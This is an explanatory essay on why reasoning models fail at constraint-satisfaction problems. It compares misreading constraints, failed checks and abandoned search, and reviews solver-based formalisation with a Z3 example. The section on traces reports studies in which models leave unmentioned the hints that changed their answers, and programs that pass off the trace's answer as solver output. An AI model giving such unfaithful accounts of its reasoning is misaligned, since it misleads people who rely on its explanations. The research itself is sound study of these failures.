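The best-known claim that reasoning models give up comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025). They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, R1, o3-mini and other models on four puzzles that they could make steadily larger. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve jumping checkers and stacking blocks.

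Every model's accuracy eventually fell to almost zero. As a model approached that point, its traces grew longer and then shorter, although they were mostly well below its output limit. Yang and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in token use on their hardest problems. When Claude failed on large puzzles, it often settled on a wrong answer early and spent the rest of the trace on it. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that there is a limit to how far these models can extend their reasoning as problems grow. The shorter traces are the best evidence in the study that the models were ending the search early.

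Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of search because a short recursive procedure gives every move, leaving nothing to explore. When the researchers put the procedure in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. They evidently had trouble carrying out the steps, whether or not they could have found the procedure themselves.

Even a small, constant error rate would produce something like this collapse, because $n$ disks need at least $2^n - 1$ moves. A model that gets 99.5 per cent of its moves right would solve the puzzle with five disks (31 moves) about 86 per cent of the time, with eight disks (255 moves) 28 per cent of the time, and with ten disks (1,023 moves) less than 1 per cent of the time. This can't be the whole explanation, since Claude got more than 100 moves right with ten disks but made its first mistake within 50 moves with twelve.

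Two popular objections to the study were that the models ran out of room to write their answers and that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Both appeared in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a widely shared reply written mostly by Claude Opus. The Decoder later reported that Lawsen had meant the reply as a joke and that it was full of errors, so the objections need support from other sources.

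The objection about output limits holds only for very large towers. At ten tokens a move, the limit of 64,000 tokens would allow about 6,400 moves, fewer than the 8,191 that 13 disks require. But the models were already failing at around eight disks. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time continuing from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They usually followed the rules but moved disks back and forth without ever reaching the goal.

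The objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct. A boat for three people can't get six or more pairs across, and Shojaee and colleagues used that boat for all their larger puzzles. A model's failure on the unsolvable puzzles isn't evidence about its ability to find solutions. But Claude also failed the puzzle with three pairs and a boat for two, which can be solved in 11 crossings.

When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, but had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. The 100-pair puzzle takes about 200 crossings but hardly any search, because one pair can row back and forth and fetch another pair each time. No such repeating routine can exist for a boat for three, since it would also get six pairs across, which is impossible. With five pairs, the model has to find one of a few valid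 sequences, and an early mistake can make the rest of the attempt fail.

The puzzle with few solutions was harder than the one with a long answer, as the search view predicts. This evidence comes from one model and ten attempts at each puzzle, but it is more relevant to timetables and colourings than any of the Tower of Hanoi results.

### Formulas that are harder for a solver

If language models search in roughly the way solvers do, the same formulas should be hard for both. Random 3-SAT can't test this properly, because the formulas that are hard for solvers also have a particular ratio of clauses to variables, which a model could detect without searching. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, July 2026) compared formulas that have nearly the same ratio but differ greatly in how hard they are for a solver.

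Each formula describes a graph whose edges can be on or off. Every vertex has a rule that the number of "on" edges touching it must be odd or must be even. Adding these numbers over all vertices counts every "on" edge twice, so the total is always even. If an odd number of vertices have the "odd" rule, the total would have to be odd, so the formula has no solution.

Verma used two kinds of graph, ladders and expanders. A solver can handle a ladder easily by working along the rungs, a few edges at a time. An expander is too well connected to have such a natural order, and proofs using the standard logical steps of SAT solvers grow exponentially with its size. The solver Glucose ran into 3.3 times as many contradictions on the expanders as on the ladders at about 12 variables, and 51 times as many at about 60.

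The language models showed no consistent difference. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 3 were more accurate on the ladders, by 20 and 17 percentage points, but Llama 4 Maverick was 32 points less accurate. The average difference across the three was 1.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

This is weaker evidence against the search view than the figure of 51 suggests. Verma tested the models' accuracy on formulas with 12 to 30 variables, where the expanders were mostly about 3.5 times as hard for Glucose. None of the three was a reasoning model, and they had only to classify each formula as satisfiable or unsatisfiable, without giving a witness. Llama 4 was right about all the solvable random formulas and wrong about all the unsolvable ones, the same score it would have got by always answering "satisfiable". If a model isn't searching, there is no reason to expect its accuracy to depend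 on how hard a formula is to search.

Verma also tested whether the models depended on how a formula was written, by renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses, which leaves the logic unchanged. The test used pigeonhole formulas, which state that some number of pigeons can each have their own hole when there is one hole too few, which is impossible. Llama 3.3 correctly judged all five formulas in their standard form but only 6.7 per cent of the relabelled versions, probably because it had recognised the standard form as a textbook example. It also wrongly rejected 18.8 per cent of *solvable* formulas that resembled the pigeonhole ones, compared with 2.1 per cent of random formulas of the same size and ratio. Llama 4, the other model in this test, judged almost none of the pigeonhole formulas correctly in either form.

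There is less evidence about reasoning models. Verma left gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model trained on R1's outputs out of the main comparisons because they failed to give a readable verdict on more than 70 per cent of the formulas. If they had run out of tokens, Verma excluded the kind of failure that the search view predicts. One reasoning model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, gave enough answers to compare its output length across formulas. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, it used a median of 9,998 on the ladders and 8,385 on the expanders, although a solver has to work harder on the expanders. With twice the limit and larger formulas, there was no clear difference.

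Nemotron had far more trouble with random formulas that have no solution, although these took Glucose less effort than either the ladders or the expanders. All 28 of its readable answers on them used up the smaller limit, and only 3.6 per cent were right. On solvable random formulas, it was right every time. So its search did give out, but on formulas that are easy for a solver. Glucose typically ruled out every assignment of 24 variables after meeting only 11 contradictions. A trace of 16,000 tokens has room to describe 11 dead ends, so Nemotron probably chose its branches badly, repeated itself, or made mistakes in its deductions.

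## Telling a misread constraint from a failed check

Any of the three views can explain almost any single wrong answer, but they call for different remedies. More time to search won't help a model that has invented a rule, and rereading the prompt won't help one that has run out of time. So it helps to know how much a failed answer reveals about its cause, and which further tests would reveal more.

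### From symptom to cause

| Symptom | Capture failure | Verification failure | Search failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a solvable problem impossible | Added a constraint | Found a valid assignment and rejected it | Stopped before covering the possibilities |
| Gives an assignment that breaks a rule | Dropped or altered a constraint | Skipped the check or made a mistake in it | Guessed |
| Rejects a valid assignment that the user supplies | Added a constraint | Made a mistake in the check | None, because there is nothing to search for |
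| Runs out of tokens | Added a constraint that left nothing to find | Kept rechecking an answer it already had | Had too many possibilities to cover |

An invalid assignment can sometimes narrow the list of possible causes. In the earlier example of a four-vertex path, with edges 0–1, 1–2 and 2–3 and two colours, two of the 16 assignments are valid, six break one edge, six break two and two break all three. If a model drops a single edge and does everything else correctly, any invalid answer it gives must break exactly one edge. An invalid answer from random guessing breaks exactly one edge only 6 times in 14. Red, blue, red, red breaks one edge, so it is a little over twice as likely to come from a dropped edge as from random guessing. Red, red, red, blue breaks two edges, so a single dropped edge can't explain it.

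This is weak evidence, because models seldom guess at random. A model will also tend to break the constraint on only one edge if it submits the best attempt from an unfinished search or makes one mistake while checking.

### Four further tests

The easiest test is to ask the model to list the constraints it is using, then compare that list with the original. For a graph, a program can make the comparison. If a model calls the path impossible to colour and lists an edge 0–2 that isn't in the original, it probably misread the graph. A correct list is weaker evidence that the model used the right constraints, because it may copy the edges accurately when asked but have used different ones while solving. R1 similarly stated the rule for clauses in logical formulas correctly but later misapplied it.

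If the trace is visible, the next step is to find the first false statement that the answer depends on. A false statement about the prompt ("0 and 2 are joined") points to capture. A false comparison ("1 and 2 have different colours", when both are blue) points to verification, and a false claim to have covered everything ("no other cases remain") points to search. The first false statement matters most because a misreading near the start can make every later claim about the remaining cases false too. Mistakes that the trace later corrects don't count. By this test, R1's failure on the ten-variable formula that Hazra and colleagues print is a capture failure, even though the trace ends like an abandoned search.

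The third test, which Heyman and Zylberberg used on invented edges, checks whether the answer would be right if the misread constraints were the real ones. On small problems, answers often pass by luck. The path lacks three edges, and adding either 0–2 or 1–3 would mean two colours are no longer enough. If a model invented one of the three at random, but answered "impossible" for an unrelated reason, it would still pass two times out of three. The pass rate means little until it is compared with the rate for random inventions on the same problems.

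Finally, a researcher can give the model its own answer to judge in a fresh session. If the model rejects an invalid assignment and names the broken constraint, it can check, so it probably skipped the check the first time or submitted a guess. If it accepts the assignment, going through the constraints one by one should show whether it misreads them or compares the values wrongly, as the 500 colourings did for GPT-4. If the model answered "impossible", the researcher would have to give it a valid assignment from a solver. The model's search probably failed if it accepts this assignment, but if it rejects it, the reason it gives may be an invented constraint.

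A fresh session also removes the old trace, which can make a capture failure look like a skipped check. If models confuse their own text with the prompt, as Heyman and Zylberberg suggest, an edge that a model invented halfway through a long trace may not reappear in a new session. The model will then reject its old answer. The third test can still detect the capture failure because it uses the original trace.

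### Listing the conditions first

Another way to find the cause of a failure is to change one step and see whether the answers improve. The best-studied prompt aimed at the capture step comes from work on unstated constraints. In February 2026, a question spread on social media asking whether you should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away if you want to wash your car. Most chatbots said to walk, even though the car has to be there.

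*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 prompts of this kind, called the Heuristic Override Benchmark. In some prompts the hidden constraint doesn't apply, for example because the person only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash. The intervention is an instruction to list the conditions necessary for the goal before answering.

The project's results page, *Leaderboard, probes, and mitigation*, reports that the instruction raised accuracy from 70.3 to 79.3 per cent for Llama 4 Scout and from 81.7 to 88.0 per cent for GPT-5.4, with no gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the later paper, Li and colleagues separated prompts where the constraint applied from those where it did not, and counted a prompt as correct only if the model got it right ten times out of ten. Llama 4 Scout fell from 66.9 to 57.0 per cent on prompts where the constraint applied. Its whole gain came from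 the other prompts, where it rose from 28.4 to 58.2 per cent. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds, by 10.6 and 12.1 points.

Those prompts were not closely matched, so Li and colleagues built a second set, CORE-100, in which the two versions of each scenario differ by a few words at most and human raters agreed on the right choice for each. For each model they measured selectivity,

$$S = p_A - p_R,$$

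where $p_A$ is how often the model makes the choice that respects the constraint when the constraint applies, and $p_R$ is how often it makes that choice when the constraint doesn't apply. A model that always says "drive" scores zero, however good its accuracy on the usual car-wash question.

Listing the conditions changed selectivity by between −0.044 and +0.027 on the four models tested. Selectivity dropped most for GPT-5.4. The prompt barely affected its choices when the constraint applied, but it applied the constraint 4.9 points more often when it shouldn't have. Only one of 12 planned comparisons between prompts and models showed a gain that remained significant after statistical correction, and it was for a different prompt. Asking R1 to imagine that the most prominent resource was missing reduced its selectivity far more, from 0.84 to about 0.53.

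A prompt meant to stop models from dropping constraints can therefore make them add ones the user never stated. In a timetable or a colouring problem, the user has stated every constraint, so a program or a person can compare the model's list with the original and delete any extras. These experiments didn't include that comparison, so they don't show how well a corrected list would work.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, argue that some of these failures happen after the model captures the constraint but before it checks its answer. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, to detect whether the hidden constraint applied. The probes were right 94.5 per cent of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B, but their readings correlated only weakly with the models' preferences between the two answers.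 They then took the internal state from a prompt that stated the constraint and copied it into the model as it processed the ordinary version. This multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 600 in Qwen3-14B but had almost no effect in GPT-OSS-20B.

On their account, the models register the constraint but don't use it, so a model might pass the restatement test and still answer as if the constraint weren't there. However, the probes may have picked up some other difference in wording between the two versions of each scenario.

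Li, Krishnan and Padman also report that listing the conditions does much more harm than it did on CORE-100. Averaged over ten models, accuracy rose by about 4 points where the constraint applied and fell by about 38 where it didn't. The grading may explain much of the difference. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, graded every answer in their study, while a program graded the CORE-100 answers by reading which option the model had chosen.

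When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a description of the constraint along with the answers to grade, it marked as wrong 95 of 96 correct answers to scenarios where the constraint no longer applied. When it was given only the question, the correct answer and the response, it graded all 480 responses correctly. Qwen3-32B may have made the same mistake on a large scale if it was also given the constraint. The fourth test above carries a similar risk, so the judging model should get the original problem and the proposed answer, with no hint about which rule is in doubt.

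### Checking a supplied answer first

*Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* tests a prompt that seems aimed at the checking step. The prompt gives the model a possible answer, which can be as arbitrary as the number 1, and asks the model to verify it before solving the problem. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B from 90.9 to 95.8 per cent and that of Llama 3.1-8B from 84.2 to 88.6. On the harder MATH500 problems, the gains were 3.2 and 7.0 points. Responses were 22 to 46 per cent longer on average, depending on the benchmark.

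Neither of those is a reasoning model, but Gemini 3 Pro Preview is. With the prompt, it scored 94.9 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and made about 30 per cent fewer errors. On only 198 questions, that is roughly four fewer mistakes, which could be chance.

The researchers think that checking a wrong answer first helps a model use constraints it would otherwise overlook. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. A model may subtract $1.00 from $1.10 and answer ten cents, without applying the condition about the difference in price. If it first has to check the answer "the ball costs $1", it calculates that the bat would cost $2 and the total would be $3, not $1.10. It has then written down both conditions and can use them to solve the problem.

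If this is right, a prompt that asks for a check works by repairing capture, so an improvement from it doesn't show that the original failure was one of verification. Arbitrary supplied answers such as "1" and "2025" worked about equally well, so the benefit seems to come from going back to the problem. But the models may instead have benefited from writing more about the problem before committing to an answer. The experiments did not include a prompt that asks the model only to restate the conditions. If restating worked just as well, the case for capture would be much stronger.

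The paper also gives a formal argument, but it covers only misreadings that leave out constraints. It assumes that every constraint the model uses is real, so the true solution is always among the answers the model might consider. This assumption fails when the model invents a constraint. Suppose the model believes that the path has an edge 0–2, and the prompt supplies the valid colouring red, blue, red, blue. Checking the colouring against the imagined graph reveals a conflict because vertices 0 and 2 are both red, which seems to confirm the model's mistaken belief. To correct it, the model would have to notice that the edge isn't in the prompt.

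A model can misread a constraint even when it writes the constraint down. In one problem, repairs increased a house's value by 150 per cent. The model correctly rejected the supplied answer of 1 and returned to the right sentence, but misread it, taking the final value rather than the increase to be 150 per cent of the purchase price.

A researcher could separate the effect of checking from that of rereading, both here and in the detailed checks of Bohnet and colleagues. The model would write its own list of constraints, then check candidate answers against that list with the original prompt removed. Any benefit that remained would have to come from checking, and the rest would have come from rereading.

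### Traces, summaries and token limits

Two of the four tests rely on the trace, which may not report what produced the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, added hints, such as an answer suggested by the user, to 498 multiple-choice questions and counted how often 12 open reasoning models acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. An earlier study had found a rate of 39 per cent for R1. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such influences significantly more often than non-reasoning models.

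A keyword search in Young's study found acknowledgements of the hints in about 87.5 per cent of the traces but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. The explanation given with an answer is therefore much weaker evidence than the trace, which is another reason to be cautious about the invented edges in Gemini's explanations. But hints differ from constraints, and a model might not mention that it followed a user's suggestion yet still record its deductions about a graph accurately.

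Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) give a stronger reason to doubt that a false step causes a wrong answer in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes, using traces in a formal notation that a program could check line by line. When one model found a correct path, its trace was valid 81 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 56 to 89 per cent, but the share of valid traces fell to 43 per cent. Models trained on traces from unrelated mazes did about as well as those trained on the right traces, and sometimes much better.

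In such a model, the first false statement in a trace could be unrelated to the answer. But these models had about 380 million parameters and were trained only on mazes, so they are weak evidence about R1. The errors on the adversarial graphs are more relevant because they don't depend on reading the traces.

A trace's reliability may also depend on the problem. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict R1's final answer from its internal state partway through a trace. On MMLU, where most questions test recall, the probes could often identify the answer long before it appeared in the trace. On the harder questions of GPQA-Diamond, the probes' predictions improved as the trace got closer to the answer. Constraint problems take many steps, so their traces may resemble those for GPQA-Diamond, but the study covered only multiple-choice questions.

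The same method could test whether an invented edge leads the model to answer "impossible" or only justifies a decision it has already made. If a probe could detect that answer before the false edge appeared in the trace, the edge would probably be a justification. If the internal state changed only after the edge appeared, the edge would be a much more plausible cause.

Outsiders can't run these tests on many of the strongest models, because the developers hide the trace. Anthropic tells developers that the thinking text they see is a summary and "never the raw chain of thought". OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that its open gpt-oss models provide the full trace but its hosted models do not. A summary can easily leave out the line where a model added an edge. With these models, researchers can still ask for a list of constraints, have the model judge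 an answer in a fresh session, or build problems where a particular misreading would change the answer.

A response cut off by a token limit can be mistaken for a search failure. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking* guide, the tokens a model spends on thinking count towards its total output limit. Heyman and Zylberberg tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on eight-vertex graphs with a limit of 9,000 tokens, and 421 of 6,600 responses were cut off. They reran these with twice the limit, and every response finished. If they had counted the unfinished responses as errors, about 6 per cent of all trials would have looked like search failures.

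A tight token limit can also lead a model to skip its final check. OpenAI lets developers set how much effort GPT-6.2 Astra spends thinking, so two studies of the same model may test very different amounts of search and checking. Running each problem at two token limits would help identify the cause of an error. An error that disappears at the higher limit came from an unfinished search or a skipped check, while one that persists is more likely to come from a misreading.

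### A two-by-two experiment

A better test would vary constraint capture and answer checking independently on the same problems. No such experiment on a leading reasoning model appears to have been published. The test would have four conditions. In two of them, the model would get the problem only in ordinary prose. In the other two, it would also get a formal version of the constraints that someone had verified against the original. One condition in each pair would add an outside checker that tests every assignment the model proposes and reports only whether it passes. If an assignment failed, the model could try again, with a limit of ten attempts in total.

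Several details affect whether the results would mean anything:

- Putting a formal list in the prompt isn't enough, since models invented edges even when the prompt listed all the real ones. The model should be able to query the list as it works, for example by asking which vertices are joined to vertex 5. The program that answers mustn't compare colours, or it would also be acting as a checker.
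- The checker mustn't name the broken constraint, because that would restore a constraint the model had dropped.
- The conditions without a checker should also allow ten attempts, with the model choosing which answer to submit. Otherwise the checker would get credit for the extra attempts.
- The score should be the share of problems solved. A sound checker stops every invalid assignment under all three views, so the validity of the accepted answers couldn't tell the views apart.

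The table gives invented results for 100 solvable problems, to show the pattern that each view predicts in its pure form.

| Main cause of errors | Prose only | Verified constraints | Checker | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread constraints | 60 | 90 | 70 | 92 |
| Failed checks | 60 | 62 | 90 | 92 |
| Search gives out | 60 | 62 | 63 | 65 |

If misreading is the main cause, supplying verified constraints should produce most of the improvement. A checker would help with some answers that break a dropped constraint, but not with answers of "impossible". If failed checks are the main cause, the model already produces valid answers in many of its attempts, and the checker only has to pick them out. If the main cause is that the search ends before finding a valid answer, the checker will replace wrong answers with reports of failure but won't solve many more problems. A larger token limit should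 then help more than either the checker or the verified constraints.

False-infeasible answers are worth counting separately. Giving models verified constraints should make these answers much rarer if the models invent rules, but should change little if they stop searching early. A real model probably does both, in proportions that could change as problems get larger.

Kawada's repair rounds come closest to the condition with both aids, and their low repair rates look more like the bottom row of the table than the other two rows. But the models had only two chances to repair an answer, and they could still have misread the list of constraints in the prompt.

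## What remains when a solver does the search

If a solver does the search, the model only has to write down the constraints, so a failure in the model's own search can't cause a wrong answer. Neither can a failed check, because the solver's answer satisfies every constraint the model wrote. The model can still misread a constraint, so the remaining errors should show how often models get constraints wrong, provided that they write constraints incorrectly for the same reasons they misread them.

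### Early successes

Borazjanizadeh and Piantadosi (2024), in *Reliable Reasoning Beyond Natural Language*, had GPT-4 translate word problems into Prolog, a programming language that searches for values satisfying stated rules. GPT-4 solved 8 per cent of 12 constraint puzzles when it reasoned in text and 100 per cent with Prolog. One puzzle says that four people are standing between Bob and Alex in a queue. In text, the models considered only the order with Bob in front, while Prolog tries both orders if the rule allows both. GPT-3.5 gained less from Prolog because it wrote the constraints correctly only about half the time.

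The best-known success is a travel-planning system described in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It was built for TravelPlanner, a benchmark of requests for trips within the United States that set requirements such as a budget or a means of transport. A language model turned each request into steps in English, then turned each step into code for Z3, an SMT solver. With Claude 3 Opus as the model, the system met every requirement for 93.9 per cent of 1,000 test requests. On a set of 180 requests, it scored 93.3 per cent, while o1-preview, which had all the necessary information and wrote its plans directly, scored 10.0 per cent.

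However, people had already done much of the translation. The prompt contained three worked examples from the benchmark's training set, with steps for nine aspects of a trip and hand-written code for almost all of them. The model mostly had to adapt constraints that someone had already written correctly. The method also worked on four other kinds of problem, including a delivery-style routing task, when the prompt contained only one travel example and a short description of the new problem. GPT-4o found the best solution to 72 to 100 per cent of the 25 problems of each kind.

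Few of the system's failures came from the search. The solver exceeded its 30-minute limit on 1.3 per cent of the requests. With the weaker model Mistral Large, the system produced a plan for only 69.9 per cent of the test requests, but 97 per cent of those plans were right. Most of its failures were therefore visible to the user, who got no plan rather than a wrong one.

Solvers are still much better than models at exhaustive search. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Oh, Stern and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could list the combinations of yes-or-no conditions that fit a content-moderation policy. GPT-5 missed more than 99 per cent of the combinations that the solver Z3 can list.

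### A meeting written as constraints

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara need a two-hour meeting between 9 and 18, starting on the hour. Ana is busy from 9 to 12, Ben from 13 to 16, and Cara from 9 to 10. With Z3, the whole problem takes a few lines of Python:

```python
from z3 import Int, Or, Solver, sat

s = Int("s")                           # starting hour
solver = Solver()
solver.add(s >= 9)                     # the day starts at 9
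solver.add(s + 2 <= 18)                # the day ends at 18
solver.add(Or(s + 2 <= 9, s >= 12))    # Ana is busy 9-12
solver.add(Or(s + 2 <= 13, s >= 16))   # Ben is busy 13-16
solver.add(Or(s + 2 <= 9, s >= 10))    # Cara is busy 9-10

if solver.check() == sat:
    print(solver.model()[s])
else:
    print("impossible")
```

Ben's line requires the meeting to end by 13 or start at 16 or later. The program contains no instructions for searching. It prints 16, the only starting time that works.

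Now suppose the model writes 16 instead of 18 for the end of the day, the slip that Amonkar and colleagues found in one of their programs. The meeting then has to start by 14. Ana's line rules out 9, 10 and 11, Ben's rules out 12, 13 and 14, and the program prints "impossible". The solver's proof is correct, but it applies to a day that ends two hours too early.

A slip can also loosen a constraint. If the model writes that Ben is free from 15 onward, both 15 and 16 satisfy the program, and Z3 may print 15, a time when Ben is still busy. That answer would pass a check against the same faulty constraints, as with the dropped edge in the path graph.

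### Translating compared with answering directly

Amonkar and colleagues tested how well models translate without hand-made code to adapt. They gave six models 100 problems from each of four sets: fitting meetings into calendars, planning trips between cities, arranging a day of visits to friends, and solving logic-grid puzzles. R1, Qwen3-32B, o3-mini and GPT-5 are reasoning models, while DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B are not. Each model tried three methods: answering directly, writing an ordinary Python program, and writing a program that called Z3. If a program crashed or found no plan, the model could revise it up to five times.

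Translating did worse than answering directly in 12 of the 16 combinations of reasoning model and problem set, and in 4 of the 8 combinations for the other two models. That makes 16 of 24, although the paper's abstract gives 15. The gap was most consistent on trip planning, the hardest set.

A solver helps most when the constraints are easy to state but hard to satisfy. This can explain the apparent conflict with *MathConstraint*, where access to programs and solvers raised the frontier models' scores by 28 points on average. A graph-colouring or queens problem has a few short rules and a hard search, whereas planning a day of visits to friends involves a long list of particular times, places and travel distances but an easier search.

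Accuracy also fell as problems gained constraints. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and problem set, Python programs were less than half as accurate on the fifth of problems with the most constraints as on the fifth with the fewest. Small errors add up during translation, as they do when a model checks a long list of edges. Many researchers had expected a smaller drop, since the work of translating grows only in proportion to the length of the problem. Some of the drop may also come from faulty search code, because in an ordinary Python program the model has to write the search as well as the constraints.

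The researchers examined 80 failed programs, all from Qwen3 or GPT-5, with five for each combination of problem set, programming method and model. Most of the errors of meaning were wrongly stated constraints, including 95 per cent of those in Qwen3's programs. Missing constraints and mistakes in defining or calling the solver were much less common. The sample is too small to support fine distinctions between problem sets, but the findings are consistent with the effects of revision. Revision removed most crashes and most reports that no plan existed, but wrong plans remained because nothing prompts a revision when a program returns a plan.

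### Unanswered problems and wrong answers

A larger study found more dropped constraints and many problems that the solver failed to solve. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, had three models write one program for each of 100 combinatorial problems, then ran the programs on 4,577 instances of different sizes. The models wrote ordinary Python, Python that called the solver OR-Tools, or MiniZinc, a language for stating constraints, which used the same solver. The table gives the percentage of instances solved correctly and, in brackets, the percentage of returned answers that were correct.

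| Program | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Python | 63.4 (81.2) | 60.6 (85.6) | 29.1 (60.9) |
| Python with OR-Tools | 70.2 (89.3) | 71.6 (87.8) | 43.9 (83.9) |
| MiniZinc with OR-Tools | 52.2 (92.4) | 54.4 (92.5) | 30.0 (88.8) |

When GPT-5.3-Codex wrote Python programs that called OR-Tools, the programs gave a wrong answer on about 8 per cent of instances and no usable answer on about 21 per cent, mostly because they reached the 256-second time limit. Search failures therefore still occurred, but in the solver instead of the model. Some of them may result from how the model stated the problem, since a solver can take far longer with one correct statement of a problem than with another.

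In the most common kind of wrong answer, the solver found a solution that satisfied the model's version of the problem but not the reference version. Wang and colleagues examined the programs behind 750 of the 837 such answers from Python with OR-Tools, and every one had mistranslated the problem. In 38 per cent of cases, the model had silently dropped one or two constraints. In 36 per cent, the output had one meaning in the program and another in the grader, much like the misnamed bins in *ConstraintBench*. In another 16 per cent, the model had mistaken the problem for a familiar one and written constraints for that instead. For example, it required a shopper to visit every market, as in the travelling-salesman problem, when the shopper needed only enough markets to buy everything. The last 10 per cent came from misreading special values in the data, such as a zero that the model took to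 mean "no connection".

These percentages are a poor guide to how often each mistake happens. They count instances, and all 750 instances come from 12 problems, so a single dropped constraint can account for dozens of them. The percentages do show that a program can run, use a sound solver and still omit a rule that was in the text.

Models sometimes add constraints to narrow the search, not because they misread the problem. When Wang and colleagues asked for efficient programs, the share of DeepSeek-V3.2's returned answers that were wrong doubled from 16 to 32 per cent with OR-Tools called from Python, partly because the model added bounds it had not proved. The share changed little for the two stronger models, whose added bounds were more often correct. An unproved bound makes $C'$ differ from $C$, just as an invented edge does.

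### Solving inside the trace

Reasoning models often don't leave the search to the solver. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, November 2026) followed up the earlier study by examining what models write before the program. The researchers collected 2,000 traces and programs from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B on problems involving calendars, visits to friends, logic grids and block stacking. Another language model labelled them, and the researchers checked samples of its labels.

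In 85 per cent of the traces, the model had started solving the problem itself by trying values or ruling them out. This took up 24 per cent of all reasoning tokens, and in 77 per cent of the traces it led to a complete answer. Most of this work was wasted, because the program usually recomputed the answer from scratch.

But 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran, or 9 per cent, took at least part of their answer from the trace. Of these, 47 printed an answer the model had already worked out, 88 fixed some of the decisions in advance, and 28 ran a search arranged to end at the trace's answer. The printed answers look like a solver's output but carry no guarantee. The 26 that were right all passed the usual check of the output, so that check can't distinguish them from answers a program computed.

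When the trace's answer was wrong, programs that borrowed from it usually repeated the mistake. None of the 19 programs that printed the answer was correct, and only 1 of the 13 that fixed some decisions to match it was correct. Of the 84 programs that searched independently, 32 per cent were correct.

The more useful evidence on the capture view is that 37 of those 84 independent programs gave the *same* wrong answer as the trace. A day of visits can be planned wrongly in many ways, so two separate searches would seldom make the same mistake by chance. If the model had misread a constraint before it wrote either the trace's answer or the program, both would have solved the same wrong problem. The researchers point out that their judge may instead have missed programs that borrowed from the trace in subtler ways. Checking those 37 programs for a shared false constraint would show which explanation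 is right.

Hiding the problem's values was the most effective way to stop models from solving in the trace. On the calendar and friend-visiting problems, Amonkar and colleagues replaced each name, time and distance with a placeholder such as "Person1" or "T1", and the program received the real values only when it ran. This cut the tokens spent on solving by 97 per cent. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, which could be chance. Warning the model in the prompt reduced the share of the trace spent on solving by only about a quarter.

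Placeholders also prevent some misreadings. A model that isn't given the number 18 can't miscopy it as 16, although it can still use T3 where it needs T4. If copying errors had caused most of the failures, accuracy should have risen by more. The largest rise was from 66 to 82 per cent, for GPT-OSS-120B writing Python to plan visits to friends. On 13 of the 28 problems it newly solved, its earlier program had borrowed from the trace. For these models, most of the remaining errors probably concerned how constraints fit together rather than single numbers. The researchers extracted the values for the models, but in practice someone would still have to extract them correctly from the user's request.

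### Repair by minimal unsatisfiable core

A solver can help find some mistranslations. When constraints conflict, a program can extract a minimal unsatisfiable core, which is a set of constraints that can't all hold together but becomes satisfiable if any one is removed. The simplest method removes each constraint in turn, reruns the solver, and puts the constraint back only if the others can be satisfied without it. The constraints left at the end form a core, and finding it takes at most one solver run per constraint.

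In the meeting program with the day ending at 16, this method discards only Cara's line. The core is the start of the day, the false end of the day, and Ana's and Ben's busy times. The core doesn't identify the false constraint, but it gives the model four lines to compare with the request. In a timetable with 200 constraints, narrowing the conflict to four would save a lot of rereading.

Hao and colleagues had already used cores for travel requests that really were impossible, so that the model could suggest a change such as a higher budget. On 39 such requests, with simulated users, their system reached a feasible plan 78.6 per cent of the time with the core and 63.7 per cent without it. *From Errors to Proofs*, in August 2026, used cores to check the model's translation of the problem. When the model's program was unsatisfiable, the repair prompt listed the core, and the model could either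 correct a constraint that misstated the problem or leave the program unchanged if every constraint in the core was faithful. It could make up to three repairs.

One problem was to schedule six workers over five days. The model's first program had no solution, and the unsatisfiable core contained seven constraints: the staffing rule for the last day and the limit on each worker's shifts. The model identified its staffing rule as stricter than the text required and loosened it, and the next run produced a valid roster.

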